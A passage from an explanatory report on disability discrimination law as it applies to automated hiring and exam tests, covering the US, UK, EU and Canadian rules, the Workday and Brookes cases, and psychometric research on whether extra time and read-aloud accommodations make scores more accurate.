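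These were preliminary orders, so the court decided only what Enyart was likely to prove. It also deferred to the Justice Department's interpretation of the statute, a practice the Supreme Court ended in 2024. A testing body could now ask a court elsewhere to interpret the statute afresh, although the Supreme Court said its ruling did not by itself overturn earlier decisions.

Exam bodies need not supply an aid that would fundamentally alter the skill or knowledge being tested or impose an undue burden. If they ask for medical evidence, the request must be reasonable and limited to the accommodation the candidate wants. They must also give considerable weight to accommodations the person has received in similar settings, so a university applicant whose school always gave them extra time should not have to prove the need from scratch.

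### Who enforces the American rules now

The EEOC enforces the ADA's employment rules against private employers, and the Justice Department enforces them against state and local governments. Both now focus less on unintentional discrimination. *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), an annual review by the law firm Seyfarth Shaw, links the EEOC's removal of its AI documents to a 2025 executive order against *disparate-impact* liability. Under that doctrine, an employer can be liable for a practice that disproportionately harms one group, even if the employer did not intend to discriminate.

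In September 2025 the EEOC gave its field offices until the end of the month to close every investigation that rested only on disparate impact. It sent the people affected letters allowing them to sue on their own. It is unclear whether the offices counted ADA screen-out complaints among these cases. The agency has also eliminated the jobs of many of the statisticians and economists who would analyse a hiring algorithm.

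The Justice Department's guidance on hiring technology was still on its ADA website at the start of July 2026, and still referred readers to the removed EEOC document. By then, the department had published a much more sceptical view of another statute, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which covers race, colour, religion, sex and national origin. In *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), dated 9 June, the Office of Legal Counsel, which gives legal advice within the federal government, concluded that the EEOC's rules on disparate impact are unconstitutional. In its view, an employer need only show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests are presumptively job-related.

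The ADA's screen-out rule is separate from Title VII's disparate-impact provision and is worded differently. An ADA claim can start from one person whom a test has wrongly rejected, without the disparity between groups that a Title VII disparate-impact claim starts from. Congress wrote the rule into the ADA, so the EEOC cannot repeal it by withdrawing guidance.

The constitutional argument is also hard to apply to disability. The Office's main concern is that employers will make decisions based on race to avoid liability. It left age discrimination law aside because age is not a "suspect class", a category such as race for which courts demand an especially strong justification. The Supreme Court declined in 1985 to give disability that status. The ADA also requires employers to consider disability when they provide accommodations.

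The opinion could still affect ADA cases indirectly. The ADA and Title VII both use the terms "job-related" and "consistent with business necessity", and employers may argue that the Office's lenient reading should apply to both statutes. Even if a court agreed, the employer would still have to meet the ADA's condition about reasonable accommodation, which Title VII lacks.

A group of former EEOC leaders called the DOJ's disparate impact opinion "legally flawed", according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance; Former Agency Leaders Call DOJ's Disparate Impact Opinion* (2026). The law firm notes that the opinion doesn't bind the courts, and that individuals and state agencies can still bring cases. The EEOC has since sent the White House a proposal to withdraw decades-old hiring guidelines, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. If these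 are the Uniform Guidelines, as seems likely, withdrawing them would change little for disabled applicants, whom they never covered.

The EEOC still brings accommodation cases. *EEOC alleges UPS ghosted deaf applicant who needed an interpreter* (Romero, 2026) describes one about a man who arrived for orientation and found no interpreter. But the agency files few cases of any kind. The law firm Littler (2026) counts about 97 lawsuits on substantive issues in the year to September 2026. Most disabled applicants who want to sue will have to do so without the EEOC, and they must first file a charge with it within 180 days, or 300 days where a state or local discrimination law also applies.

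### Mobley v. Workday and the vendor's liability

*Mobley v. Workday* may establish how far a software company is itself liable for discrimination in hiring. Derek Mobley sued in February 2023, after applying for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's recruiting software. He was rejected every time, and he inferred that software had made some of the decisions because they came almost at once or in the middle of the night. Other applicants have since joined the case, which alleges discrimination by age, race, sex and disability.

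One of them, Jill Hughes, has asthma and is a cancer survivor. She claims that hiring software can pick up *proxies* for poor health, data that indicate an illness without naming it, such as medical leave or a work history that fits a period of treatment and recovery. Removing the word "disabled" from a CV would not remove these proxies. In 2022, the EEOC had described a simpler case, in which a chatbot rejects everyone with a long gap in employment, including people who stopped work for medical treatment.

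On 22 June 2026 Judge Rita Lin let Hughes's ADA claim proceed. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that Workday had objected that the proxy theory was new and that the court had not authorised it. Lin found that the theory fell within the permission she had given Hughes to amend her complaint. She did not decide whether Workday's software uses such proxies, which Hughes still has to prove.

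Workday told HR Dive that the claims are false, that its customers keep full control of hiring, and that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits". This doesn't fully answer a claim about proxies, because an unbroken work history can look like a job qualification.

The same order let claims under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act go ahead, partly because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from its headquarters in the state. Lin relied on *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks* (2023), in which California's Supreme Court held that a company carrying out regulated tasks for an employer can be directly liable for its own conduct. A vendor in California may therefore be liable for a discriminatory test along with its customers, even if the rejected applicant lives elsewhere. The plaintiffs also argued that Workday counts as an employer because it uses the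 same procedures to hire its own staff, but Lin struck out that theory because they did not have permission to add it.

### California, Colorado and New York City

California has the most detailed state rules for disabled applicants. Since 1 October 2025, regulations under its Fair Employment and Housing Act have expressly covered automated decision systems. Under these regulations, software that measures reaction time or dexterity, or analyses a person's voice or facial expressions, may discriminate against people with certain disabilities, and the employer may need to provide an accommodation. A game or puzzle that is likely to reveal a disability is also a possible medical inquiry. Employers must keep data from such systems for four years. A court may consider whether the employer tested the system for bias, and how well.

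Separate California privacy regulations apply to hiring software that replaces, or substantially replaces, human decision-making. From 1 January 2027, covered businesses must give notice before using such software and, with some exceptions, let people opt out.

Colorado's law is less settled. Its 2024 act on high-risk AI included a duty to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, such as discrimination based on disability. Legislators postponed the start to 30 June 2026, then moved to replace the act with a narrower one based on notice, explanation and human review, planned to start in January 2027. Employers there should check the current text before designing a process around it. Colorado's older Anti-Discrimination Act, which D.K. also invokes, already covers disabled applicants.

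New York City requires an independent bias audit, no more than a year old, for software that substantially assists or replaces human decisions about hiring or promotion. The audit compares how often the tool selects people, or gives them above-median scores, by sex and by race or ethnicity. It does not cover disability, so a tool could pass while rejecting all deaf candidates, and an employer shouldn't present the audit as evidence that disabled people get fair scores. Employers must also notify candidates ten business days before using the tool and explain how to request another selection process or an accommodation. The city's rules don't require employers to provide the other process, although the ADA may.

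### Great Britain

The Equality Act 2010, which applies in England, Wales and Scotland, gives a disabled applicant three main ways to challenge a test. Suppose an employer's software marks a woman down for pauses caused by her stammer, and the employer rejects her as a result.

Section 15 covers unfavourable treatment because of something arising from a disability. The pauses arise from the stammer and the low mark led to the rejection, so she does not have to show that other people who stammer would fare badly too. The employer can defend itself by proving that its treatment of her was a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. It also has a defence if it did not know of her disability and could not reasonably have been expected to know.

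Under section 19, on indirect discrimination, she would challenge the rule or practice that the employer applies to everyone. She must show that it puts both her and others who share her disability at a particular disadvantage. The employer cannot defend itself by saying it did not know of her disability, but it can again argue that the practice is proportionate.

Section 20 requires reasonable adjustments when a practice puts a disabled person at a substantial disadvantage. The Act defines "substantial" as more than minor or trivial. The duty includes providing aids and giving information in an accessible format. Showing that the test is proportionate in general does not exempt an employer, because the duty depends on whether the particular adjustment is reasonable. The duty applies only if the employer knew, or could reasonably have been expected to know, of both the disability and the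 likely disadvantage.

An autistic applicant won under all three sections over a multiple-choice test in *Government Legal Service v Brookes* (2017).

Section 60 of the Act also restricts health questions before a job offer, but allows an employer to ask whether someone needs adjustments for an interview or test. Bodies that award professional qualifications do not have to lower a *competence standard*, the level of ability that the qualification certifies, but they may have to change how they test for it.

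Because what an employer knew matters in British law, employers have an incentive not to look for signs of trouble. One that never looks may find it easier to say that it did not know. Ignoring warnings is risky, however, because a tribunal could decide that an employer should have known if its software had recorded repeated transcription failures.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act classes most software for selecting job applicants as high-risk, along with software that decides admission to education or marks students' work. Providers, the companies that develop these systems, will have to manage risks, use suitably representative data and make the systems accessible to disabled people. Their instructions must describe, where appropriate, how well a system performs for particular groups. Providers must also design each system so that a human overseer can disregard or reverse its output.

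Employers and schools that use the systems are "deployers" under the Act. They must tell candidates that the software is in use and assign competent people to oversee it. Anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role in it. Software that performs only a narrow preparatory task may be exempt from these duties, but not if it profiles people.

The EU has postponed the high-risk duties for these uses to 2 December 2027. A directive from 2000 already protects disabled applicants by requiring employers in every member state to provide reasonable accommodation.

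Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has prohibited the use of AI in workplaces and schools to infer people's emotions from biometric data, such as the face or voice, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's guidelines extend "workplace" to recruitment. A video interview system that rated an applicant's enthusiasm from facial expressions would therefore be unlawful, but one that rated it from the transcript would probably not be. The ban would probably not cover a test like Emotify either, because the applicant, not the AI, interprets the faces.

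### Canada's voluntary standard

Canada has gone furthest in describing the problem of people who fall outside a system's assumptions, though not in binding law. *Accessible and Equitable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (CAN-ASC-6.2:2025) is a voluntary standard from Accessibility Standards Canada, a federal body that can recommend its standards to the responsible minister but cannot enforce them.

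The standard defines *statistical discrimination* as the harm that statistical reasoning does to people who are far from the average in the data. It distinguishes this from biased data because better representation doesn't fix it. Even if a training set contained the right share of people with severe dysarthria, they would still be few and unlike one another.

Under clause 11.2.6, organisations should not subject disabled people to AI-assisted decisions unless those people give informed consent and have access to an equivalent alternative. The alternative must match the original in availability, timeliness, cost and convenience. A human interview three weeks after the automated one, when the employer has filled most of the places, would not qualify. Under clause 11.4.3, the person may choose between a process without AI and one in which a human directly oversees and verifies the AI's decision.

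Under Clause 12.4.2, an organisation's planners, developers and operators must have the expertise to recognise when fairness requires excluding some people from AI-assisted decisions because they are statistical outliers. The standard also directs organisations to report performance separately for disabled people and not to use AI to analyse their emotions.

A right that depended on an organisation knowing who is disabled would miss people who do not disclose their disability. Clause 11.4.3 largely avoids this by offering the choice of a human process to clients, employees and anyone else the decision affects. An employer elsewhere could voluntarily do the same. It would cost money, since people without disabilities might also choose the human process, but nobody would have to reveal a diagnosis to get a usable test.

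### The duties compared

| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who bears it | Defence or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADA, 12112(b)(6): screening out | A test or criterion rejects, or tends to reject, a disabled person who could do the job | Employer, often including for its vendor's test | Job-related and necessary for the business, and no reasonable accommodation would solve the problem |
| ADA, 12112(b)(7): accurate results | An applicant with impaired sensory, manual or speaking skills takes a test | Employer | The test is meant to measure the impaired skill |
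| ADA, 12112(b)(5): accommodation | The employer knows of the limitation, usually from a request to it or its vendor | Employer | Undue hardship |
| ADA, 12112(d): medical inquiries | A test seeks health or disability information before a job offer | Employer | Questions about ability to do the job, and documents supporting an accommodation request |
| 28 CFR 36.309: exams | A disabled person takes an admission, licensing or certification exam | Private exam body | Fundamental alteration of what the exam measures, or undue burden |
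| California employment regulations | An automated system disadvantages a disabled applicant or reveals a disability | Employer, and a vendor acting for it | Business necessity or undue hardship, depending on the claim; bias testing counts as evidence |
| New York City audit law | Software substantially assists or replaces a hiring or promotion decision | Employer or employment agency | The audit omits disability |
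| Equality Act, section 15 | Unfavourable treatment because of something arising from disability | Employer or qualifications body | Proportionate means to a legitimate aim, or reasonable ignorance of the disability |
| Equality Act, section 19 | A general practice disadvantages people who share the disability, including the applicant | Employer or qualifications body | Proportionate means to a legitimate aim |
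| Equality Act, section 20 | A practice, or the lack of an aid, causes substantial disadvantage | Employer or qualifications body | The adjustment is not reasonable; for employers, also reasonable ignorance of the disability or disadvantage |
| EU AI Act: high-risk duties, from December 2027 | Use of AI to select applicants, admit students or mark their work | Provider and deployer, with different duties | Narrow preparatory tasks, unless the system profiles people |
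| EU AI Act: emotion recognition | AI infers emotions from biometric data at work or in education | Provider and deployer | Medical or safety reasons |
| CAN-ASC-6.2:2025 | An AI-assisted decision affects a disabled person | Any organisation that adopts the standard | Voluntary unless a law or contract requires it |

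## Separating the skill from the way it is tested

To apply most of these rules, an employer or exam body has to describe the skill it wants separately from the test it uses. It should do this before choosing the test, because it may be tempted to define the skill in whatever way justifies a refusal once a candidate has asked for a change.

### Four things to write down

For each task in the assessment, the employer should record:

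1. the skill it claims to measure;
2. the behaviour it takes as evidence of that skill;
3. the other abilities a person needs in order to show that behaviour;
4. whether the job or course needs those abilities too, and at what level.

The third entry lists many of the system's design assumptions. If the job doesn't need an ability on that list, requiring it adds construct-irrelevant variance, and the employer should remove the requirement or offer a way around it. If the job does need the ability, the employer can usually test it, but may still have to consider whether the person could do that part of the job with an accommodation.

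This procedure is a short version of *evidence-centred design*, a method developed at ETS by Robert Mislevy, Linda Steinberg and Russell Almond. *Implications of Evidence-Centered Design for Educational Testing* (Mislevy and Haertel, 2006) describes it as organising a whole assessment around the argument it is supposed to support. Designers first study the subject or job, then set out a claim about the person, the evidence that would support it, why it would, and any other explanations for a high or low score. They specify the scoring model, write the questions and run the test only after that.

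The other explanations matter most for disabled people. *Conditional Inferences Related to Focal and Additional Knowledge, Skills, and Abilities* (Mislevy, Haertel and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of a genetics task in which students predict the coat colours of mice by dragging symbols into a grid on a screen. A student who understands the genetics may still fail because she can't tell the colours apart, can't drag the symbols or can't read English well enough to follow the instructions. Each of those abilities belongs in the third entry.

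For the fourth entry, *Using Evidence-Centered Design and Universal Design for Learning to Design Science Assessment* (Haertel, DeBarger and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of a classroom spelling bee. Spelling a word aloud takes working memory as well as knowledge of spelling, and a teacher preparing pupils for a competition that forbids writing may reasonably count memory as part of the skill. The ability to speak is almost certainly not part of it, so a pupil who has difficulty speaking could type the word or point to the letters. The spoken format does no harm if everyone in the class can say letters aloud, but employers rarely know their applicants that well, so they should record the demand for speech anyway.

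A task can also test the right skill at the wrong level, as when a teacher gives second graders words that are much too hard. An employer makes the same mistake if it requires a radio announcer's diction for a job that involves a few phone calls a week.

*Universal design* means planning something from the start so that as many people as possible can use it. The Center for Assessment's *A New Framework for Universal Design of Assessment Systems* (2024) traces the original principles to Ron Mace, an American architect. Haertel and colleagues combined a version of universal design developed for teaching with evidence-centred design. They sorted the incidental demands of a test into six groups: perception, language and symbols, cognitive processing, the physical and expressive skills needed to respond, planning and self-monitoring, and motivation.

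The six groups make a useful checklist for the third entry, because people filling it in tend to consider only sight and hearing. In a recorded interview, for example, a candidate may also have to remember a three-part question, plan an answer in a minute and keep talking without any reaction from a listener.

### Government Legal Service v Brookes

Terri Brookes, a law graduate with Asperger's syndrome, applied in 2015 to train as a solicitor with the Government Legal Service, which provides lawyers to the British government. The service received several thousand applications a year for about 35 places. It first gave every applicant an online *situational judgement test*, a computer-marked multiple-choice test of how a person would handle situations at work.

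Brookes asked to answer the same questions in a few written sentences instead. The service said it had no alternative format but could allow extra time, which was no help because the test had no time limit. She scored 12, apparently out of 22, and the service afterwards set the pass mark at 14. An employment tribunal upheld her claims of disability discrimination, and the Employment Appeal Tribunal dismissed the service's appeal in *The Government Legal Service v Ms T Brookes* (2017).

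| Entry | The service's test |
|---|---|
| Skill claimed | Making effective decisions |
| Behaviour taken as evidence | Choosing the options that the scoring key counts as right |
| Other abilities needed | Imagining a hypothetical situation; working out what an ambiguous question means; settling on a fixed option without explaining why |
| Does the job need them? | Coping with ambiguity, yes; choosing between fixed options without giving reasons, no |

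The service argued that the test's format could not be separated from the competency being tested. Its lawyer said that if a test is "commensurate with" a competency, a tribunal should generally treat it as justified and require no adjustment. An employer should not have to change a test so much that it no longer shows whether someone can do the job.

The service had some evidence for this. Trainees already in the job had answered the test questions, and a consultant testified to a continuous link between their answers and their performance. The consultant concluded that the multiple-choice format made it "possible to say for certain" whether an applicant had shown the competency. Written answers would require human judgement, cost more and be harder to organise. The service also argued that autistic applicants' difficulties went beyond the format, because they lacked the judgement and the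 ability to handle ambiguity that the work demanded.

This last point was the service's best because, if true, a change of format would have hidden a real weakness. The employment tribunal rejected it because neither psychiatrist who gave evidence directly supported it. The tribunal also didn't accept that government legal work was "unique", since lawyers elsewhere do demanding work too. Brookes agreed that the service needed to measure decision-making, and asked only that it let a few people show the skill in another way if they requested it.

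The tribunal accepted that running two formats side by side would make candidates harder to compare and might make marking less objective. But it decided that the disadvantage to Brookes outweighed these problems, and found that the service had refused her "on principle rather than on practical grounds". It awarded her £860 and recommended that the service apologise and make its psychometric testing more flexible.

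It is less clear that Brookes missed out on a place because of the format. Her own psychiatrist said that some autistic people do well on such tests because they think logically. The tribunal relied on circumstantial evidence: she fitted the profile of people whom both experts expected to struggle, a university she attended had accepted that written answers should replace multiple-choice questions where appropriate, and only one of the few applicants who declared autism had passed. Nobody offered another reason for her score. The tribunal admitted that it could not be certain, but found it more likely than not that she failed because of her Asperger's. The Employment Appeal Tribunal said she didn't have to prove that, only that the format made the test substantially harder for her to pass.

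Employment Law Worldview, a law-firm blog, comments that some employers may find this standard of proof "disconcertingly low", since perhaps several hundred applicants without disabilities also narrowly failed. This is a fair point about what a single score can prove, but the service could have got better evidence by letting Brookes write her answers.

Written answers would have removed only some of the difficulties in the table's third entry. Brookes could have explained how she understood an ambiguous question, and a marker could have judged her reasoning. But she would still have had to imagine the situations, which both experts' evidence suggested was hard for her.

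### When the test and the skill are hard to separate

The service relied on *Lowe v Cabinet Office*, an earlier case where an employment judge had found that the method of testing and the competency were effectively the same thing, so the employer could not change one without changing the other. The tribunal in *Brookes* distinguished the case, and the appeal tribunal saw nothing wrong with that reasoning. *Lowe* was a first-instance decision by a judge sitting alone, so it did not bind later tribunals. Still, the method and the competency are sometimes inseparable. Employment Law Worldview gives the example of hammering nails straight, which a written test cannot assess.

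A practical way to tell such cases apart is to ask whether the job includes the behaviour in the second entry. Hammering nails is part of a carpenter's job. Government lawyers don't choose between fixed options for a computer to mark, but they do write short explanations of what they would do and why, so the format Brookes asked for was arguably closer to the job than the one she got.

Time limits are harder to classify. Justin Burke, who had multiple sclerosis, was training to be a solicitor and asked for more time in his exams. An employment tribunal decided that the time limit was a competence standard, because solicitors have to work quickly under pressure, and so the duty to make adjustments did not apply to it. (Universities have a similar exemption for competence standards, as *Reasonable accommodation for disabled university students* explains.)

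When Burke sought a further appeal, Lord Justice Lewison accepted that working under time pressure was a competence but thought it arguable that a particular time limit was only a way of testing it. In *Burke v The College of Law & Anor* (2012), the Court of Appeal left that question open and dismissed the appeal because the college had already made reasonable adjustments, including 60% extra time, rest breaks and splitting each exam over two days. Burke had wanted up to three clear days at home for each paper.

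The fourth entry includes a level because of Lewison's distinction. An exam body that writes "speed" there can justify almost any time limit. If it writes "can advise on a routine problem within an afternoon", it can work out how much extra time a candidate could have before the exam stopped testing that ability.

A candidate can also ask for a change that removes the skill requirement itself. In the Employment Appeal Tribunal's *Mrs A D Wade v Sheffield Hallam University* (2013), a librarian with an allergic condition had a reaction at a job interview, and the university held the interview again elsewhere. She argued that it should have appointed her without a competitive interview. The interview panel had found that she fell well short of the job's essential criteria, and the tribunals held that the university did not have to waive them. The venue belongs in the third entry, and the essential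 criteria belong in the first because they describe the skills.

### One interview for two jobs

Whether a change to a test is fair depends on what the test measures. Mislevy and colleagues point out that reading a passage aloud to a student is appropriate if the test measures how well the student draws conclusions from it, but not if it also measures the ability to decode print.

Suppose an employer uses an automated video interview to fill two jobs, one in telephone sales and one in data entry. Software transcribes the spoken answers and scores the words and the pace of speech. A candidate who stammers asks to type the answers instead.

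| Entry | Telephone sales | Data entry |
|---|---|---|
| Skill claimed | Explaining a product aloud and answering a customer's doubts | Copying records accurately and noticing mistakes |
| Behaviour taken as evidence | A spoken account of persuading a doubtful customer | A spoken account of finding and correcting an error |
| Other abilities needed | Hearing or reading the question; speaking in a way the software can transcribe; speaking without long pauses; composing an answer quickly | The same |
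| Does the job need them? | Understanding questions and replying fairly promptly, yes; speech that software can transcribe, no | Reading, yes; the others, no |
| Effect of typed answers | A modification, because they don't show how the person explains something aloud | An accommodation, because the account of the error is the same |

Sales staff need to speak in a way customers understand, so the employer can refuse typed answers for the sales post. But it shouldn't keep the software's score, because people may follow speech that software garbles. A trained assessor could instead listen to the recording and judge the explanation, disregarding any stammering that wouldn't stop a customer from following it. This would still test spoken explanation, without the transcription errors.

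The answer for sales also depends on how the work is done. If the team mostly uses text chat, typed answers would be better evidence than spoken ones. Job titles don't give enough detail to tell, so the person filling in the table should watch the work or ask someone who does it.

For a data entry job, letting candidates type their answers doesn't change what the interview measures, but it doesn't make the interview a good test either. Plenty of people can talk convincingly about accuracy and still copy records carelessly. A short exercise with real records would measure the skill more directly for everyone, although the exercise would need its own table, starting with whether it works with a blind candidate's screen reader.

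### How the procedure fails

An employer can fill in all four entries and learn nothing if it defines the skill as whatever the tool measures. Mislevy and colleagues observe that in traditional standardised testing, the way developers write and administer the questions "implicitly" defines the construct. The service's evidence in *Brookes* came close to such a definition. If effective decision-making means choosing the answers that successful trainees choose, the multiple-choice test measures it perfectly by definition. An applicant who reasons well but picks other answers then has no way to show that reasoning.

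Automated scoring makes this mistake easy. A vendor supplies a score labelled "teamwork", and the employer copies the label into the first entry and the software's features into the second. To avoid it, someone who knows the job should write the first entry before seeing the product, then name a second way a person could show the same skill. If nobody can think of one, and the job doesn't include the behaviour being tested, the employer has probably described the tool rather than the skill.

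The procedure also fails when *the skill is too vague*. Almost every job needs "communication", and a stammer, a deaf accent, a flat tone of voice, slow typing and little eye contact can all seem relevant to it. Every ability in the third entry then gets a "yes" in the fourth, and every accommodation seems to change the skill being tested. The employer should specify who has to understand what, and by what means. "Can explain a bill to a customer by phone or email" allows for someone who communicates well in only one of those ways.

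A requirement for a broad skill can survive a legal challenge if the employer has spelled out what the skill involves, as in the Employment Tribunals' *Mr D Boland v Office for National Statistics* (2025). Boland, who is autistic, applied to lead the technical work on the visible part of a new website. The office sent him the main interview questions 24 hours ahead and agreed that only one panel member would question him. His total score was the third highest of the seven candidates, but he got 3 out of 7 for communication between technical and non-technical people, and anything below 4 ruled a candidate out.

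The question asked for an example of winning people's support to solve a risky design or software problem. Boland described going over the head of a colleague who opposed him. The panel marked him down because the published role description required the ability to "mediate and mend relationships", and his example showed him avoiding that. He argued that this criterion disadvantaged him because his disability made confrontation harder. The tribunal found that his low mark came from choosing a poor example, not from difficulty communicating, since he had prepared his answer in writing and read it out.

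The office could defend its criterion because the criterion described something more specific than speaking fluently, but it could have made the criterion much easier to find. The role description was part of about 83 pages of documents, and the question asked about support, not repairing a relationship. An employer that wants evidence of a particular behaviour should name it in the question.

Boland's request was vague too. He wanted the panel to assess the criterion through "autistic communication", and the tribunal rejected this partly because nobody could explain what the phrase meant. If he had asked to show how he had settled a disagreement by email, for example, the office would have had a specific behaviour to compare with the demands of the job.

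## Judging whether an accommodation makes the score more accurate

An employer that has described the skill separately from the test can argue that a particular accommodation does not change the skill being measured. Test results can then show whether that is true. A rise in one candidate's score is weak evidence, because the same change might raise anyone's score. Psychometricians, who specialize in measuring abilities and traits, therefore use three other checks.

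The *interaction hypothesis* holds that an accommodation raises the scores of people who need it and nobody else's. It assumes that everyone else already does as well as they can under standard conditions. *Differential boost* is an easier standard to meet because everyone may gain, as long as disabled people gain more. *Predictive validity* is how well a score predicts later performance, such as university grades or success in a job. An accommodated score should predict later performance about as well as a standard score does.

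### An invented example

Suppose researchers give two different tests to disabled and non-disabled people, with and without extra time.

| | Standard time | Extra time | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First test, disabled people | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| First test, others | 80 | 82 | 2 |
| Second test, disabled people | 60 | 72 | 12 |
| Second test, others | 80 | 90 | 10 |

On the first test, the differential boost is 12 − 2 = 10 points. Strictly, the interaction hypothesis fails because the others gained too, but two points could easily come from chance or practice. On the second test, the others gain 10 points and the boost shrinks to 2, so the time limit was evidently holding most people back. If the test is meant to measure knowledge, the limit adds irrelevant difficulty for everyone.

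The gap between the two groups depends on who gets the extra time:

| Who gets extra time | Gap on the first test | Gap on the second test |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 20 | 20 |
| Disabled people only | 8 | 8 |
| Everybody | 10 | 18 |

If speed is not part of the skill, the last row is accurate. On the first test, giving extra time only to disabled people is off by 2 points from that row, and giving it to nobody is off by 10. On the second test, these errors are reversed. The differential boost is therefore the error from giving extra time to nobody, and the other group's gain is the error from giving it only to disabled people. Much of the dispute over extra time is about which of these two tests real exams resemble.

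The design of an experiment can falsely suggest that an accommodation helps only students with disabilities. In 1991 Runyan tested 16 students with learning disabilities and 15 without, recording their reading scores after 20 minutes and again when they had finished. Only the students with learning disabilities gained significantly. But Zuriff later pointed out that anyone who finished within the 20 minutes had no way to improve.

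### The evidence on extra time

Sireci, Li and Scarpati, in *The Effects of Test Accommodation on Test Performance* (2003), reviewed 38 empirical studies of disabled students and English learners for the US National Research Council. In most of the studies relevant to the interaction hypothesis, every group gained from accommodations, and the students they were intended for usually gained more. The reviewers proposed revising the hypothesis to require only that the intended students gain more than others, and published a journal article on the hypothesis in 2005.

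An accommodation may help disabled students only slightly more than it helps others. Sireci and colleagues describe a 1999 meta-analysis by Chiu and Pearson, which pooled 20 studies of various accommodations. Extra time raised disabled students' scores by 0.37 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread) and other students' by 0.30. On a test with a standard deviation of 15 points, that is about 5.5 and 4.5 points. Chiu and Pearson warned that results varied so much between studies that the averages could mislead.

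The size of a boost also depends on the comparison group. Huesman and Frisbie gave sixth graders more time on a reading test. Those with learning disabilities improved by 0.61 of a school grade, while students without disabilities improved by 0.38 in one district and 0.09 in another. The boost was therefore 0.23 or 0.52, depending on the district. An employer should compare disabled candidates with other applicants for the same job, rather than with whatever group the vendor had available.

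The fullest recent review is *Extra time in assessments*, by Cuff, Keys and colleagues (2025) for Ofqual, England's exam regulator. It covers 37 studies, of which 32 are American and about a quarter used the same reading test. Most found some benefit from extra time. Disabled students commonly gained more than others, but in some studies everyone gained about equally, and in a few nobody gained.

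Much of this variation comes from how tight the time limit is. When Munger and Loyd removed the limits from language and maths tests for fifth graders, scores barely changed, because most pupils with and without disabilities already finished in time. Lawrence Lewandowski and colleagues deliberately used tests that were hard to finish even with extra time, and students without disabilities gained at least as much as disabled students. An employer therefore can't use a figure from another test without checking how rushed its own candidates are.

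Newer research has not settled the matter, partly because many of the studies are small. The National Center on Educational Outcomes (NCEO) in Minnesota found 13 accommodation studies from 2024. Eight had fewer than 50 participants, and only six compared the effects of accommodations.

Two larger studies used computer records from the 2017 National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), a national test of American pupils. The eighth-grade maths test had 30-minute blocks, and pupils with extra time could take 90 minutes. *Universal by Design* (Ogut, Yin and colleagues, 2025) compared 530 disabled pupils who used their extra time with 1,140 who had it but stopped within the standard limit. After adjusting for background and school, it found that those who used the extra time were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to get a question right. However, pupils who keep working may also be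 more motivated or know more maths.

Suk and Park (2026), in *Causal Mediation and Functional Outcome Analysis with Process Data*, studied 4,130 pupils who were disabled or learning English. They estimated the effect of being offered extra time, whether or not pupils used it, and found no statistically significant gain in final scores. Only about 30% of those offered the time used it, so a real benefit to those who did would be hard to detect in the average. Pupils who were offered extra time but didn't use it still reached more questions, perhaps because they were less anxious.

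These findings are compatible because one is about using extra time and the other is about being offered it. Neither study assigned extra time at random. NAEP results have no consequences for the pupils, and people competing for a job would probably use more of their extra time than the pupils did.

The SAT, an American university admissions test, has higher stakes. Camara, Copeland and Rothschild studied students who took it twice. The verbal and maths sections were scored from 200 to 800. Students with learning disabilities who switched from standard to extra time gained 44.6 points in verbal and 38.1 in maths, while students without disabilities who had standard time on both occasions gained 12.9 and 11.8. Subtracting this ordinary retake gain leaves about 32 points in verbal and 26 in maths.

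A separate study, by Bridgeman, Trapani and Curley, estimated that 50% more time would raise the scores of students without disabilities by about 10 points in verbal and 20 in maths. Together the two studies suggest a differential boost of roughly 22 points in verbal but only 6 in maths. This estimate is rough because it combines different samples and because students who sought extra time after a disappointing first score might have improved anyway. Even so, the verbal section looks more like the first invented test and the maths section more like the second.

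### The evidence on reading aloud

Someone who has trouble reading print may ask for a person or a computer to read the questions aloud. *A Meta-Analysis of Research on the Read Aloud Accommodation* (Buzick and Stone, 2014) pooled 19 studies of schoolchildren. Disabled pupils gained 0.56 standard deviations on reading tests and 0.13 on maths tests. Other pupils also gained on reading tests, but less.

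Reading a test aloud works best on reading tests if judged by differential boost alone, but it is hardest to defend there. If the test is meant to measure decoding, the weakest decoders gain most, so the boost is large, but the score no longer measures decoding. A calculator would probably have the same effect on an arithmetic test. The National Assessment Governing Board, which sets policy for NAEP, has published advice that scores from reading tests with oral accommodations should not be combined with standard scores.

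Differential boost therefore can't distinguish an accommodation from a modification. The employer or exam body must first decide what the test measures, and then use the boost only to check whether a change that seems legitimate helps the people it is for.

Another check is whether the gains occur where the supposed barrier is. Weston gave parallel maths tests to 65 fourth graders with learning disabilities and 54 without. Reading the questions aloud raised scores by 0.64 standard deviations for the students with disabilities and 0.31 for the others. Poor readers gained more than good ones, and scores improved more on word problems than on plain calculations. This pattern is what we would expect if reading was the obstacle, and it is more convincing evidence than the overall gain.

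### Whether accommodated scores predict later performance

To check predictive validity, researchers take people who sat the test under standard conditions and work out how their scores relate to their later grades:

predicted grade = a + b × test score

They then put accommodated scores into the same equation. If people's actual grades fall below the predictions, the scores "over-predict", which may mean the accommodation inflated them.

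In 1986, Braun, Ragosta and Kaplan tested how well SAT scores predicted college grades for about 1,000 disabled students at 145 colleges who had taken the test with accommodations. For students with visual or physical impairments, the predictions were comparable to those from standard scores. For students with learning disabilities, accommodated SAT scores used alone predicted higher college grades than they earned. Adding high school grades reduced the error.

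In 2002 Cahalan, Mandinach and Camara found a similar pattern in students with learning disabilities who had extra time on the SAT. Their scores also correlated less closely with first-year grades than scores from tests taken in standard time did. The SAT alone over-predicted the men's grades by 0.21 on a standardised scale, but the women's by only 0.02. Cuff and colleagues cite this study and a 2002 study of the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) by Thornton and colleagues as evidence that some candidates may get more time than they need.

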